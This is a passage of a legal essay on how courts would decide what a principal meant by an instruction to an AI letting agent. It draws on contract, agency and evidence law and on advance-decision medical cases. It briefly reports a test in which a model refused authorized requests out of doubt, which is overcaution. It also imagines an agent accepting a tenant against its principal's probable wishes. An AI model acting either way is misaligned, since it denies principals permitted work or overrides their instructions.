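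If the owner and the agent both took "small dog" to mean one under 10 kilos, the company could not defend itself by citing a kennel club's definition. This rule, in the first row, surprises people who have heard that contract law ignores what the parties privately think.

The third and fifth rows are the most likely for the flat, and the choice between them depends on what the agent had reason to know. The owner may never have let to anyone with a dog, but the company has arranged thousands of lettings. Its files might show that 300 of its last 1,000 landlords corrected the agent when it read "small" back to them as "under 20 kilos". If so, the company had good reason to know that this landlord might mean less than that, and it should have asked her for a number.

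The owner can't win with a meaning she kept to herself, though. *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* (Cohen, 2026), a survey of the theories behind these rules, describes one that takes the average meaning as the default. Under that theory, a party is at fault if they opportunistically claim an unusual meaning afterwards or never learned the average one. If the owner says in September that by "small" she meant under three kilos, she should have to point to something from March that supports this.

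None of this helps her against the tenant, who never saw the word "small". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a principal can be bound through ostensible authority if her words or conduct led an outsider to believe that the agent could act for her, and the outsider reasonably relied on that belief. If her listing told applicants to deal with the agent, she may have to honour the lease and claim her losses from the company. An adjudicator should keep her dispute with the tenant separate from her dispute with the company, since evidence that matters in one may be irrelevant in the other.

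### What she said before she signed

Suppose that on 28 March, two weeks after the chat, the owner signed the company's standard agreement. It allows "small pets" without defining them and includes a clause stating that the agreement replaces all earlier discussions. Can she still rely on what she said in the chat?

American courts would apply the parol evidence rule, which covers earlier written statements as well as spoken ones. Earlier statements can't contradict a document the parties intended as final, and they can add consistent terms only if the parties didn't also intend the document to be complete. Courts will generally still consider earlier statements to explain an ambiguous word, though some insist on finding the ambiguity in the document first. So if she had said "under 10 kilos" in the chat, she could probably use that to explain "small", but she probably couldn't use the chat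 to add a promise of monthly inspections.

English law is stricter. In *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009), a developer had agreed to build on a landowner's site and pay extra if the flats sold well. The formula for the extra payment gave about £4.5 million on the landowner's reading and £0.9 million on the developer's. The developer wanted to use the negotiations to show what the formula meant. The House of Lords refused to change the rule against this, partly because positions shift while people bargain. It still accepted the developer's reading, because the landowner's made no commercial sense. It also confirmed that negotiations can be used to show that both sides knew a relevant background fact, or to support a claim for rectification, in which a court corrects a document that fails to record what the parties had agreed.

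An English court therefore wouldn't read "small pets" as "under 10 kilos" merely because the owner had asked for that limit in the chat. But it could use the chat as evidence that the agent knew about her sister's allergy. If both sides had agreed on 10 kilos and somebody typed 20 on the form, the court could correct it.

The reason for excluding negotiations is weaker when a principal is giving instructions. The owner wasn't haggling with her agent over dogs, so there is less reason to suspect that her words in the chat were a bargaining position. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* also requires an agent that knows what its principal meant by an instruction to read the instruction that way. The clause replacing earlier discussions may determine what services she paid for, but it would be a poor excuse for accepting a 15-kilo dog after she had named a limit of 10.

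### What her silence shows

The company might argue that the owner had accepted dogs like this before. Suppose the same agreement covered three earlier trips, the agent let the flat to someone with a 14-kilo dog each time, and the owner never complained. When a contract calls for the same kind of act repeatedly, American courts give great weight to how the parties have carried it out (their "course of performance"), provided the other side knew what was happening and had a chance to object.

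The value of the landlord's silence as evidence depends on what the agent reported to her. If each report included "Tenant has a 14-kilo beagle", her silence is good evidence that both sides treated such dogs as small. If the reports included only "Tenant found, £900 a month", her silence is evidence of nothing. Even in the first case, she may have disliked the beagles but thought them not worth a quarrel, so her silence is better evidence of how the parties used the word "small" than of what she preferred.

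English courts generally won't use later conduct to interpret a written contract, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Schuler v Wickman* (1973). But a principal's silence can still affect what authority a proxy has. In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1967), a company's chairman had been making deals on his own and telling the board afterwards, and the board had accepted this. The Court of Appeal held that this gave him implied actual authority to make such deals. The letting company could argue the same about the beagles without claiming that they changed the meaning of "small".

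### Doubt about words the agent chose

If the words are still ambiguous after all this, courts have a tie-breaker called *contra proferentem*. Between two reasonable meanings, they prefer the one that is worse for whoever supplied the words. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 similarly gives an ambiguous term in a consumer contract the meaning most favourable to the consumer.

If the owner typed "small dog" herself, the rule doesn't help her, and a court might even count the doubt against her. If she said something longer and the agent shortened it to "small dog" in its log, the agent supplied the words, and doubt should count against the company. The same applies to a form the company wrote. The case is harder if she asked the agent to draft her instructions and then approved them. She adopted the words, but the agent chose them and will also interpret them. It would be fair to count the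 doubt against the company here too, because its agent could easily have added a number.

This tie-breaker gives companies an incentive to write clearly, but it doesn't reveal what the owner wanted. A company might lose under it even though its agent understood her perfectly, so such a loss shouldn't count as a misreading when we judge how well the agent knows her.

### A mistake without fault

In agency law, what an instruction meant is a separate question from whether the agent was entitled to read it as it did. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent that doesn't know what its principal meant has authority to act on what a reasonable person in its position would take the instruction to mean, given the context and its duties to the principal. An agent can therefore be wrong about what the principal wanted and still have acted with authority.

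English courts reached a similar result in *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). A merchant in Liverpool had asked a firm in Mauritius to buy him 500 tons of sugar, adding that 50 tons more or less wouldn't matter if it helped to get a suitable ship. The firm could find only about 400 tons within his price limit, so it shipped that, and he refused to take it. The House of Lords ruled against him because his letter could reasonably be read the way the firm read it, and the firm had acted on that reading in good faith.

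A letter to Mauritius took weeks, but an AI agent can message its principal in seconds. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff observed that an agent given an obviously ambiguous instruction may need to ask what it means before acting, if there is time, especially with modern communications. "Small" is obviously vague, and people might disagree about whether a 15-kilo dog is small. If the applicant was willing to wait until the next day, the agent should have asked the owner. If he was about to sign for another flat and the owner was on a long flight, accepting him might have been reasonable, even though the owner would object to the dog just as much.

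An agent can also be too cautious about its authority, which in this case would have left the flat empty all summer. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, a contract that spelled out its duties and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios. An AI judge passed 33 of its responses. In some of the others, the model refused requests it was authorized to carry out because it doubted that it was allowed to.

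It is also unclear what a "reasonable person in its position" means when the agent isn't a person. The agent has read about far more lettings than any human agent, which suggests a higher standard, but it may lack the common sense to see that a dog could ruin a white carpet. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual controls on agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If he is right, writing "10 kilos" into the instruction in March protects an owner better than arguing in September about what was reasonable.

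### Approval after the fact

If the agent had no authority to accept the dog, the owner can still ratify the letting when she comes home. She can do it in words, or by conduct such as continuing to take the rent when she could object. The law then treats the agent as if it had been authorised from the start.

An approval doesn't bind the principal if she didn't know she was missing material facts. If the agent told her that the tenant had "a dog" and she said "fine", picturing a terrier, she isn't bound to accept a 15-kilo dog if the weight is material. But if she knew that nobody had told her the weight and approved anyway, she took that risk. She also has to approve the letting as a whole, so she can't keep the £900 a month while rejecting the dog.

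A principal may approve what her agent did only because the alternative is worse. If removing the tenant would cost her £2,000, she might let him stay and bill the company for the carpet. Under the Restatement, a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss doesn't excuse the agent by doing so. To prevent an argument, she could write, "The tenant may stay. I don't accept that you had permission."

In law, a principal's ratification can authorise an act retroactively, but it isn't evidence of what she wanted at the time of the act. If the agent registered separate forecasts for June and September, her later approval can count only towards the September forecast. The record should include what she knew when she approved, since "fine" means more if she had read the vet's bill than if she had seen only one cheerful photograph.

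### Documents against memory

Applying any of these rules requires evidence of what people said and thought in March. The owner will offer her memory, and the company will offer its log. 33 Bedford Row's *The importance of contemporary documents* quotes at length from *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a much-cited English judgment on how to weigh the two kinds of evidence. Mr Justice Leggatt thought that the best approach in a commercial trial was "to place little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and to rely on documents and on known or probable facts. He noted that psychologists have shown memory of past beliefs to be especially unreliable, and that preparing for a trial makes it worse, because witnesses reread their statements until they remember those instead of the events. He still thought cross-examination was useful, mainly for testing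 the documents.

Other judges began to treat this as a general rule, and in *Kogan v Martin* (2019) the Court of Appeal told them not to. Nicholas Martin and Julia Kogan had lived together while he was writing the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*, and she said she was a joint author. The trial judge relied only on documents and undisputed facts, set aside her testimony, and found that Martin was the sole author.

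The Court of Appeal called this a serious error. A judge has to consider all the evidence and explain why he disbelieves a party's sworn account. *Gestmin* concerned commercial cases, which tend to produce many documents, while a couple discussing ideas at home wouldn't have written most of them down. The judge had also used the documents selectively, never mentioning a draft email in which Martin said that Kogan had been intimately involved in developing the main character.

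The first judge had also taken some documents too literally. Kogan testified that her suggestions sometimes irritated Martin, and that she was trying to soften them when she told him in an email to ignore whatever he liked of her comments because "this is totally your baby". Read literally, the email looks like an admission that the work was his. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, and in 2021 a different judge found that Kogan was a joint author with a 20% share.

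An owner might similarly write to her agent, "Do whatever you think best, you're the expert." The company will want to read this as permission to accept any dog. She may only have been ending a long conversation politely. Only her testimony can raise that possibility, though the surrounding messages may help to confirm it. An adjudicator should still read the saved exchange first, then hear the owner's explanation, then look for evidence that would support or contradict that explanation. In *Dutta*, a 2020 case that 33 Bedford Row discusses, the High Court held that a tribunal was wrong to ask whether it believed a witness before considering the documents.

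Some judges are wary of *Gestmin* for other reasons. According to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (2019), Judge Gore objected that Leggatt's remarks about memory weren't a statement of legal principle and rested on no expert evidence. In a 2023 lecture, *Judging Truth from Memory*, the Court of Appeal judge Popplewell accepts much of the psychology but argues that it also gives reason to doubt documents. People misperceive events as they happen, for instance by hearing agreement because they expected it, and a note made an hour later will contain the same mistake. The wording of a request can also bias a note, as when a manager asks an employee to write up the meeting "in which the other side gave their agreement".

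*Jaffé v Greybull Capital* (2024) supports his view. Two witnesses disagreed about what one of them had said at a meeting eight years earlier. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* reports that the judge thought both were plainly honest, and that one had written a note within a day of the meeting. But the judge tested the note against the other evidence and found it inaccurate. Reed Smith concludes that such documents won't necessarily decide a case.

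This objection has less force against a saved text chat, which consists of the words themselves, than against a summary of a phone call.

For notes and summaries, 33 Bedford Row suggests asking whether the writer made the record before its importance was clear, whether they had a reason to protect themselves, and whether someone could have persuaded them to write something inaccurate. It considers records from disinterested institutions, such as banks, the best kind. It also quotes a Court of Appeal judge, Lord Justice Males, on the value of a party's internal messages, in which people tend to be less guarded. So if one employee of the letting company wrote to another in June, "She'll hate this dog but we need the commission", that message would be better evidence than the polished log. A missing document can also be evidence. If the agent says that it always emails owners about dogs, and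 there is no email, a court may conclude that none was sent.

### Getting the record into an American court

In the United States, a court must first decide whether it will consider the record at all. The University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* reproduces the federal rules, which define hearsay as a statement that someone made outside the current trial, offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies.

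Rule 803(3) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for statements of a "then-existing state of mind", such as an intention or a plan. According to *§ 33.06 Present Mental Condition*, a legal textbook, such statements raise no problem of memory, carry little risk that people misperceive their own thoughts, and are often more reliable than later testimony. The exception doesn't cover a statement of memory or belief offered to prove the thing remembered or believed, unless the statement is about the speaker's last will.

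Here is how the rule would treat four things the owner might have written, if she wanted to use them to prove her case.

| Statement | Offered to prove | Under Rule 803(3) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March: "I don't want a big dog in there" | That she didn't want one in March | Admissible |
| 14 March: "The last tenant's dog wrecked the carpet" | That it wrecked the carpet | Not admissible |
| 1 September: "I don't want a big dog in there" | That she doesn't want one now | Admissible |
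| 1 September: "I never wanted a big dog" | That she didn't want one in March | Not admissible |

The first and last rows show how the rule favors records made at the time. The same person describes the same wish in both, and the court admits the description she gave at the time. She can still testify about March from memory, because the other side can then cross-examine her. The company can use her statements more easily, since a party's own statements aren't hearsay when the opponent offers them. The instruction itself often isn't hearsay, whichever side offers it. "Accept small dogs only" is an order, so a court can admit it to show what the agent was told, whether or not it was sincere.

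Rule 803(6) covers routine business records made at or near the time of the events by someone with knowledge, or from information that person supplied. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and must have made such records as a regular practice. A witness or a certificate has to establish all this, and the other side can still have the record excluded by showing that it is untrustworthy. A log the company keeps for every letting could qualify, but an account it wrote after the complaint probably couldn't. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train driver's statement about an accident, given to the railway two days later, because the railway's business was running trains and the statement was mainly useful for litigation.

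An owner's private diary wouldn't qualify as a business record, because she doesn't keep it for a business, but her solicitor's file might. Under Rule 803(7), the absence of an entry can also be evidence. If the solicitor files every permission the owner gives and the file contains none for a 15-kilo dog, the court can infer that she didn't permit one.

Under Rule 801, only a person can make a "statement", so text that an AI agent generates may fall outside the hearsay rule. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, and treated doubts about its accuracy as a matter of authentication. But if the agent's log quotes the owner, her words are still a person's statement and need their own hearsay exception.

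Another problem is that nobody can cross-examine the software. Proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output that resembles an expert's opinion to the standards for expert witnesses. The rule might affect a company that asked an AI system in September to estimate whether the owner would have accepted the dog. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

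England no longer excludes hearsay in civil cases. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, judges admit it and decide how much weight it deserves. They consider, among other things, whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events and whether anyone had a motive to misrepresent those events.

### Whether the agent's reasoning matters

The agent's log may also contain its reasoning, and lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning has any bearing on what an agreement means. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never described anyone's inner state. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to companies that have no minds, and sometimes construct it to allocate blame. On this view, an AI agent raises no special difficulty, because a court can look at what the agent wrote and did and hold the people behind it responsible.

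A standard example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later swore that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Hoffman replies that a private belief mattered even here, since the buyer had to believe the offer was serious. He also distinguishes whether someone is bound from what they are bound to. When a contract's words are ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood, and may question whoever drafted it. Toomey (2026) goes further in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*. He thinks courts look at outward signs because these are good evidence of what people intend, and he sees no reason to enforce a language model's output if it has no connection to anyone's intention.

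*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) suggests that courts look further back than the agent's reasoning, to the human principals' instructions. Hoffman notes that with older trading software, a court could examine the program and ask what its programmer knew. There is no equally dependable evidence of why a language model acted. If courts relied on the instructions, the prompt would become "the new parol evidence", and companies would try to exclude it with clauses like the one the owner signed on 28 March.

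Hoffman's draft clause, for example, provides that no prompt, log or reasoning trace is a term of the agreement, that neither side relies on any account of why an agent accepted a term, and that the final order is conclusive evidence of what the parties agreed. Both sides give up the right to demand or use such material to interpret the agreement. There are exceptions, including fraud, doubts about whether the order is genuine, and disputes over whether an agent acted within its authority.

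The exception for authority matters most in the example of the flat. If the tenant and the owner disagree about whether "one dog" in the lease allows him to swap his spaniel for a puppy, the agent's private reasoning should be irrelevant, because the tenant never saw it and relied on the words of the lease. But if the owner complains that the agent exceeded its authority, the court has to establish what the agent knew about her wishes, and the agent's reasoning might show that.

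Suppose the log for 9 June says, "She probably means under 10 kilos, but the rent is good." We can't be sure that this thought influenced the decision, but the entry still shows that the agent had produced the right reading of the owner's instruction before it accepted the dog, so it had reason to ask her. An entry saying "15 kilos is clearly small" would help the company much less than this one helps the owner, because a court would judge for itself whether that reading was reasonable. Before she signs her contract with the company, the owner should therefore check that any clause like Hoffman's keeps the exception for authority.

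## Deciding whether the principal's wishes had changed

Suppose everyone agrees that in March "small dog" meant a dog under 10 kilos. The owner could still have changed her mind by 9 June, when the agent accepted the tenant, and the wording of the March entry can't show whether she did. Courts mostly face this question in medical cases. A patient states a wish about treatment and later loses the ability to decide, and the family and doctors disagree about whether the patient would still hold that wish.

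### Remarks to friends and family

Mary O'Connor was 77 and had suffered several strokes. She was conscious and could answer some simple questions, but she couldn't swallow safely, and a New York hospital wanted to feed her through a tube. Her two daughters objected. O'Connor had worked in a hospital and seen several relatives die of cancer. Over many years she had told her daughters and a friend that she wouldn't want machines to keep her alive if she wasn't going to get better. Nobody had any evidence that she had changed her mind.

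In *In re O'Connor* (1988), New York's highest court allowed the feeding tube. It required the daughters to prove by clear and convincing evidence that their mother had firmly decided to refuse such treatment in circumstances like these. That standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than the one for criminal convictions. The court thought many people say they would refuse treatment after they watch someone die painfully. O'Connor had never mentioned feeding tubes, and she had been talking about people dying of cancer, which she wasn't. Richard Simons, one of the dissenting judges, objected that hardly anybody can foresee their own illness in the detail the majority wanted.

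The same court had accepted spoken wishes in *Eichner* (1981). Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, had joined his community's discussions of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman on a respirator whose case was in the news. He said he wouldn't want doctors to keep him alive like that, and repeated this a few months before an operation left him in much the same condition. Fox had spoken recently, on a serious occasion, and about almost exactly what later happened to him.

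The *O'Connor* court preferred written wishes, partly because it thought people who write their wishes down are more likely to say so if they change their minds. The 2008 study of false memories gives reason to doubt this, since most people whose views had changed didn't notice the change. A document still preserves the person's words and the date they were written.

In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state may demand such strong proof. Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in Missouri in 1983, when she was 25. Her parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. Their main evidence was a conversation in which she told a housemate she wouldn't want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. The court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence.

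More of Cruzan's friends then came forward with memories of similar conversations, and Missouri withdrew from the case. In December 1990 a local judge found the evidence clear and convincing. Doctors removed the tube, and she died twelve days later. The rulings differed because her parents had found more witnesses, not because her wishes had changed.

*Wendland* (2001) concerned Robert Wendland, who crashed his truck in 1993 and spent more than a year in a coma. He woke with severe brain damage. He could catch a ball and steer an electric wheelchair with help, but he could not speak. His wife wanted to stop his tube feeding, and his mother objected. A few months before the crash, after his father-in-law died on life support, Wendland had said that he would never want to live like that. But he had not described anything like the condition he woke in. A doctor later asked him questions using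 a board marked "yes" and "no". He answered yes when asked if he wanted to be left alone, and did not answer when asked if he wanted to die. The doctor wasn't sure how much he understood.

The California Supreme Court ruled that Wendland's wife had to prove her case by clear and convincing evidence and had not done so. It limited this rule to conscious patients who had left no formal instructions and appointed nobody to decide for them. Wendland had died of pneumonia a few weeks before the ruling.

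New York has since softened its position. A 2010 law lets relatives decide for most hospital patients by following the patient's known wishes or, if they can't find these out, the patient's best interests.

### The questions in the English statute

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults refuse a future treatment through an "advance decision". To refuse life-sustaining treatment, they must do so in writing, sign before a witness who also signs, and state that the refusal applies even if their life is at risk. Under section 26, a refusal that is valid and applicable has the same effect as if the patient had made it when the question of treatment arose. Relatives and doctors cannot override it just because they think it unwise.

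Sections 24 and 25 set out how a refusal can fail. They distinguish a change of mind from a case the refusal never covered, and that distinction is also useful for the flat.

| Question under the Act | A similar question about the flat |
|---|---|
| Did the patient withdraw the refusal while able to decide? | Did the owner cancel the entry on pets? |
| Did the patient later authorise someone else to decide about the same treatment? | Did she put her brother in charge of choosing tenants? |
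| Has the patient done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining a fixed decision? | Did she offer the flat to a friend with a Great Dane? |
| Is this the treatment, and are these the circumstances, that the patient specified? | Is the animal a cat? |
| Have circumstances arisen that the patient didn't foresee and that would have affected the decision? | Has her allergic sister decided to move in? |

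If there is no valid and applicable refusal, section 4 requires a decision in the patient's best interests. Whoever decides must consider the patient's beliefs, values, and past and present wishes, especially anything relevant the patient wrote while able to decide. They must therefore consider an informal record, but they don't have to follow it.

*Briggs v Briggs* (2016) shows how much weight informal evidence can carry. Paul Briggs, a police officer, was left minimally conscious after a car hit his motorbike in July 2015. He had made no written refusal of treatment and could no longer express a view. His wife asked the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who can't, to end his tube feeding. His doctor opposed this because he might improve, though even in the best case he would have needed constant care. After hearing his family describe his character and what he had said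 about such injuries, Mr Justice Charles concluded that Briggs would have refused the feeding. He held that if the court can establish such a wish with sufficient certainty, it should generally prevail over the strong presumption in favour of preserving life.

Twelve years earlier, in *W Healthcare NHS Trust v KH and Others*, the Court of Appeal was more cautious. The family and the Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own case, wanted treatment to end. The court found no sufficiently clear directive and put a heavy burden of proof on anyone proposing a course that would lead to death. But the facts of the two cases also differ, because the patient in *W Healthcare* would have felt herself starve.

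Evidence of a patient's values can also favour treatment. Inner Temple Library's *There are more things in heaven and earth that are dreamt of* (2025) describes the case of YD, who had been in a prolonged disorder of consciousness since October 2024. The court focused on what mattered to him, and this supported continuing his treatment even though his medical situation might have appeared hopeless.

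### Conduct that undoes a record

*HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), decided before the Act, is the clearest example of a lapsed wish. AE, a young woman, had signed a printed form as a Jehovah's Witness that absolutely and irrevocably refused blood. About two years later she was in hospital, needing a transfusion and too ill to decide. Her father testified that she had become engaged to a Muslim man, promised to convert to Islam and stopped attending Witness meetings. She hadn't mentioned the form during two days in hospital.

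Mr Justice Munby held that the directive no longer stood. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions* (2012), he reasoned that AE's rejection of her old faith had destroyed the assumption on which the form was based. He added that even if he was wrong, there was enough doubt to require a transfusion. The part making the form irrevocable was void, because people can't sign away their right to change their minds.

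A recorded reason helped here, as the mortgage might help with the flat. AE never said she would now accept blood, but her reason for refusing it no longer applied.

*Re PW (Jehovah's Witness)* (2021) was much less clear. Mrs W, who was 80 and had Alzheimer's disease, was bleeding from a stomach tumour. In November 2001 she had signed a form refusing blood "under any and all circumstances". She had attended Witness meetings until very recently, so no one could point to a loss of faith. The hospital discovered the form on 17 September 2021, and Mr Justice Poole held a telephone hearing that night, from 11.45 pm to 3.25 am.

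He relied on three things Mrs W had done. In 2020 she had given her four children authority over her medical care, except for life-sustaining treatment. She had not mentioned her refusal of blood, although she must have known they were hostile to her religion. Earlier in 2021 she had insisted that a hospital remove a "do not resuscitate" notice from her records, again without mentioning blood. On the afternoon of the hearing, when a doctor told her she might die without a transfusion, she replied, "in that case I would have it, if it was clean blood". Half an hour later she told the same doctor that she would rather die and had made her peace with Jehovah.

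Poole decided that the form was no longer valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests. On his reading of the Act, conduct includes what a person says as well as what they do, even after they lose capacity. The conduct has to be clearly inconsistent with the form, and a court shouldn't strain to find an inconsistency. But because the Act refers to a "fixed" decision, wavering may be enough.

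Parts of this reasoning are open to question. Mrs W had withheld power over life-sustaining treatment from children who would have wanted her to have blood, and she might have done so because she had already made that decision herself. The doctor's notes also conflict with his later evidence. On the day, he wrote that she had given a clear rationale in the second conversation and had the capacity to refuse. Within hours he had reinterpreted that conversation, and he told the court that her answers had been formulaic and that the first conversation was the better guide to her wishes. Poole found this explanation persuasive and preferred it to the notes made at the time, which was a reasonable finding under such time pressure.

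Counting wavering as change also risks mistaking random variation in someone's answers for a change of mind. If a patient's steady answer is no but one answer in nine is a stray yes, staff who ask five times have about a 45% chance of hearing at least one yes (1 − (8/9)⁵). Relatives who want a different answer are likely to get one if they keep asking. Poole had evidence beyond the two conversations, so his decision didn't depend on a single stray answer. An adjudicator in the dispute over the flat should look for similar support before treating one inconsistent message as a change of mind.

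### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

In *Re AB (ADRT)* (2025), Poole considered a recent and detailed refusal of treatment that the patient's relatives doubted was genuine. AB, 43, suffered severe brain damage in a cardiac arrest on 5 May 2024. A living will dated 3 April 2024 refused tube feeding and other treatment if he had "bad brain damage" and was unlikely to recover enough to live without full-time care. His fiancée gave it to the hospital on 28 August, nearly four months after his injury. His family claimed that somebody had forged it or pressured him into signing.

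Poole held in June 2025 that the refusal, if genuine, was valid and applicable. Nothing AB had done since his injury could count against it, because he could no longer think about it. His occasional smiles at visitors didn't show a change of mind. The judge also considered whether the long delay was a circumstance AB hadn't foreseen, and was certain that it would only have strengthened his refusal.

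Open Justice Court of Protection's *Authenticity of a “Living Will”* (2025) recounts that the court set aside four days from 30 June to decide whether the document was genuine, but the family dropped the allegation before it had to decide. Poole (2025), in *Carl Gardner, Deceased (Duration of Transparency Order), Re*, later identified AB as Carl Gardner, and 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) confirms that doctors ended his treatment once the refusal took effect. The Court of Appeal's 2026 ruling in the case concerned only the disclosure of legal documents. Poole suggested that anyone who makes such a document should give a copy to their GP, a simple precaution that would have prevented much of the dispute. The GP would then be a second source who could show that the document existed before the injury.

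In another case, a court rejected a signed record because it had never been accurate. Kitzinger (2025), who observed the hearings, describes a woman in Wales with dementia who had signed a form refusing hospital treatment in August 2023, aged 88, which included the sentence "There is no way I want to go into hospital again". According to her daughter, a nurse from a charity had filled in the form, and her mother had refused to have it read back and signed it to make the nurse leave. The neighbour who signed as a witness had reportedly not been in the room. When the daughter asked what should happen if her mother had a stroke, her mother told her to do what she liked.

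In November 2025, District Judge Keller found the refusal invalid. He held that it hadn't reflected her wishes even when she signed it, and that nobody should rely on it as evidence of them. Among the six explanations for the dispute over the dog, this corresponds to a faulty instruction rather than a change of mind. The evidence for this was mostly the daughter's memory of events two years earlier, though no party challenged the analysis the judge adopted. Some of the form's wording sounds very like an irritated 88-year-old speaking for herself, and she was extremely unhappy in hospital in 2025. Kitzinger thinks the judge was entitled to his conclusion but worries about what it means for other people's refusals. A recording of the nurse's visit would have been better evidence than either the form or the daughter's memory.

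### What gave a record weight

The cases differ in five features of the record: how specific it was, whether the person had repeated it, how recent it was, how serious the occasion was, and whether it matched what the person did later.

| Case | Specific to what happened? | Repeated? | Age of the record | Occasion | Later conduct | Earlier wish followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eichner* | Yes | Yes | Months | Discussion in a religious community | None possible | Yes |
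| *O'Connor* | No mention of feeding tubes | Yes | Spread over many years | After relatives' deaths | Nothing clear | No |
| *Cruzan* | Partly | More so once new witnesses came forward | Not long before the crash | Talk with friends | None possible | Not at first; yes after new evidence |
| *Wendland* | No | Yes | Months | After a relative's death | No answer on whether he wanted to die | No |
| *HE* | Yes | No | About two years | Signed form | Left the faith | No |
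| *Briggs* | Partly | Several relatives gave evidence | Varied | Family conversations | No view expressed | Yes |
| *Re PW* | Yes | Never reviewed | Twenty years | Signed form, two witnesses | Mixed | No |
| *Re AB* | Yes | One document | One month | Signed form, two witnesses | None possible | Yes |
| Welsh ruling, 2025 | Partly | No | About two years | Signed to end a visit, according to her daughter | Mixed | No |

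The American courts gave little weight to vague remarks. The forms in *HE* and *Re PW* were specific, but they still failed because both women had later done things that seemed to conflict with them. A very emphatic form that nobody has reviewed for twenty years is good evidence of what the person wanted when they signed it, but weaker evidence of what they wanted later.

Recency matters partly because a recent decision is more likely to be informed. In *Advance Decisions*, Ruck Keene (2026) discusses *Re AK*, a case from before the Act in which a man with motor neurone disease asked doctors to stop his artificial ventilation once he had been unable to communicate for two weeks. The judge followed his wish because it was recent and because the man knew exactly what was coming. Ruck Keene doubts that, under the Act, a person refusing treatment must still be well informed beyond what capacity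 requires. Even so, a record is more convincing if the person was well informed when they made it.

The table is not a fair sample, since families rarely go to court when they agree. The courts also applied different rules. *Briggs* and *O'Connor* involved much the same kind of evidence, and the results differed largely because the New York court in *O'Connor* demanded more proof.

The March entry on pets does well on most of these features. It names small dogs, the owner gave the same answer eleven days later, and she was at home and in no hurry. In June the entry was still less than three months old. If she had also said nothing inconsistent since, an adjudicator would need a good reason to conclude that she had changed her mind.

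### Who has to prove the change

When there is no evidence either way, a court still has to decide, so it rules against whichever side had the burden of proof.

In *HE*, Munby put the burden on whoever wanted to rely on the directive. Anyone who claimed it had lapsed had to point to something suggesting this, but once there was real doubt, the court had to favour preserving life. In *Re PW*, Poole put the burden on the hospital, which had to show that Mrs W had probably done something inconsistent with her refusal. If the evidence in a future case were perfectly balanced, the burden of proof would decide whether the patient got a life-saving transfusion. She would get it under Munby's rule but not under Poole's.

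The burden of proof also matters when the dispute is about whether someone had capacity years ago. Ruck Keene points out that the Act's presumption that people can make their own decisions is in the present tense, and that the Act doesn't specify who must prove whether somebody could decide in the past. The official code of practice starts from the presumption that they could. In the Welsh case, nobody had assessed the woman's capacity when she signed, so her own lawyer accepted that she had it. In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), the judge held that professionals should have carried out a full assessment at the time because of E's history, and he found that she had lacked capacity. The lack of an assessment can therefore support or weaken the same kind of document, depending on whether anyone had reason to carry one out.

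The usual argument for where to put the burden is that some mistakes are worse than others. The majority in *Cruzan* reasoned that if a court wrongly continues treatment, somebody can correct the mistake later, perhaps after new evidence turns up, but a death is final. New evidence did turn up in that case. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that wrongly continuing treatment is irreversible too. A patient who would have hated such an existence can't get those years back, and her family's memories of her suffer. Both points are sound, and choosing between them depends on how bad one thinks it is to be kept alive against one's will.

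The Act partly protects doctors from liability for either mistake. A doctor who treats a patient is not liable unless satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, and a doctor who withholds treatment is not liable if they reasonably believe that one does. A doctor who is unsure can therefore treat the patient, and continue while a court decides.

In the case of the flat, the March entry should stand until someone shows that the owner's wishes changed. If she claims that she turned against all dogs in May, she should have to point to a message or other sign that she did. If the company claims that she dropped her weight limit, it is reasonable to ask it for stronger evidence, because an agent that wrongly turns away a thirty-kilo dog may cost her a month's rent, while one that wrongly accepts it commits her to a lease and may ruin her carpet. The balance would be different if her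 savings had run out and another empty month meant missing a mortgage payment.

The burden of proof, like the tie-breaker for ambiguous words, doesn't show what the principal wanted. The fact that O'Connor's daughters lost doesn't mean their mother would have agreed to the tube.

### Which wish should govern

Even with perfect evidence that a wish has changed, people can disagree about which wish to follow. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this in *Life's Dominion* (1993) using the case of Margo, a woman with serious dementia who seemed very happy. Suppose that before she developed dementia, she had asked doctors not to treat any life-threatening illness she got after that. She now has such an illness and says she wants treatment.

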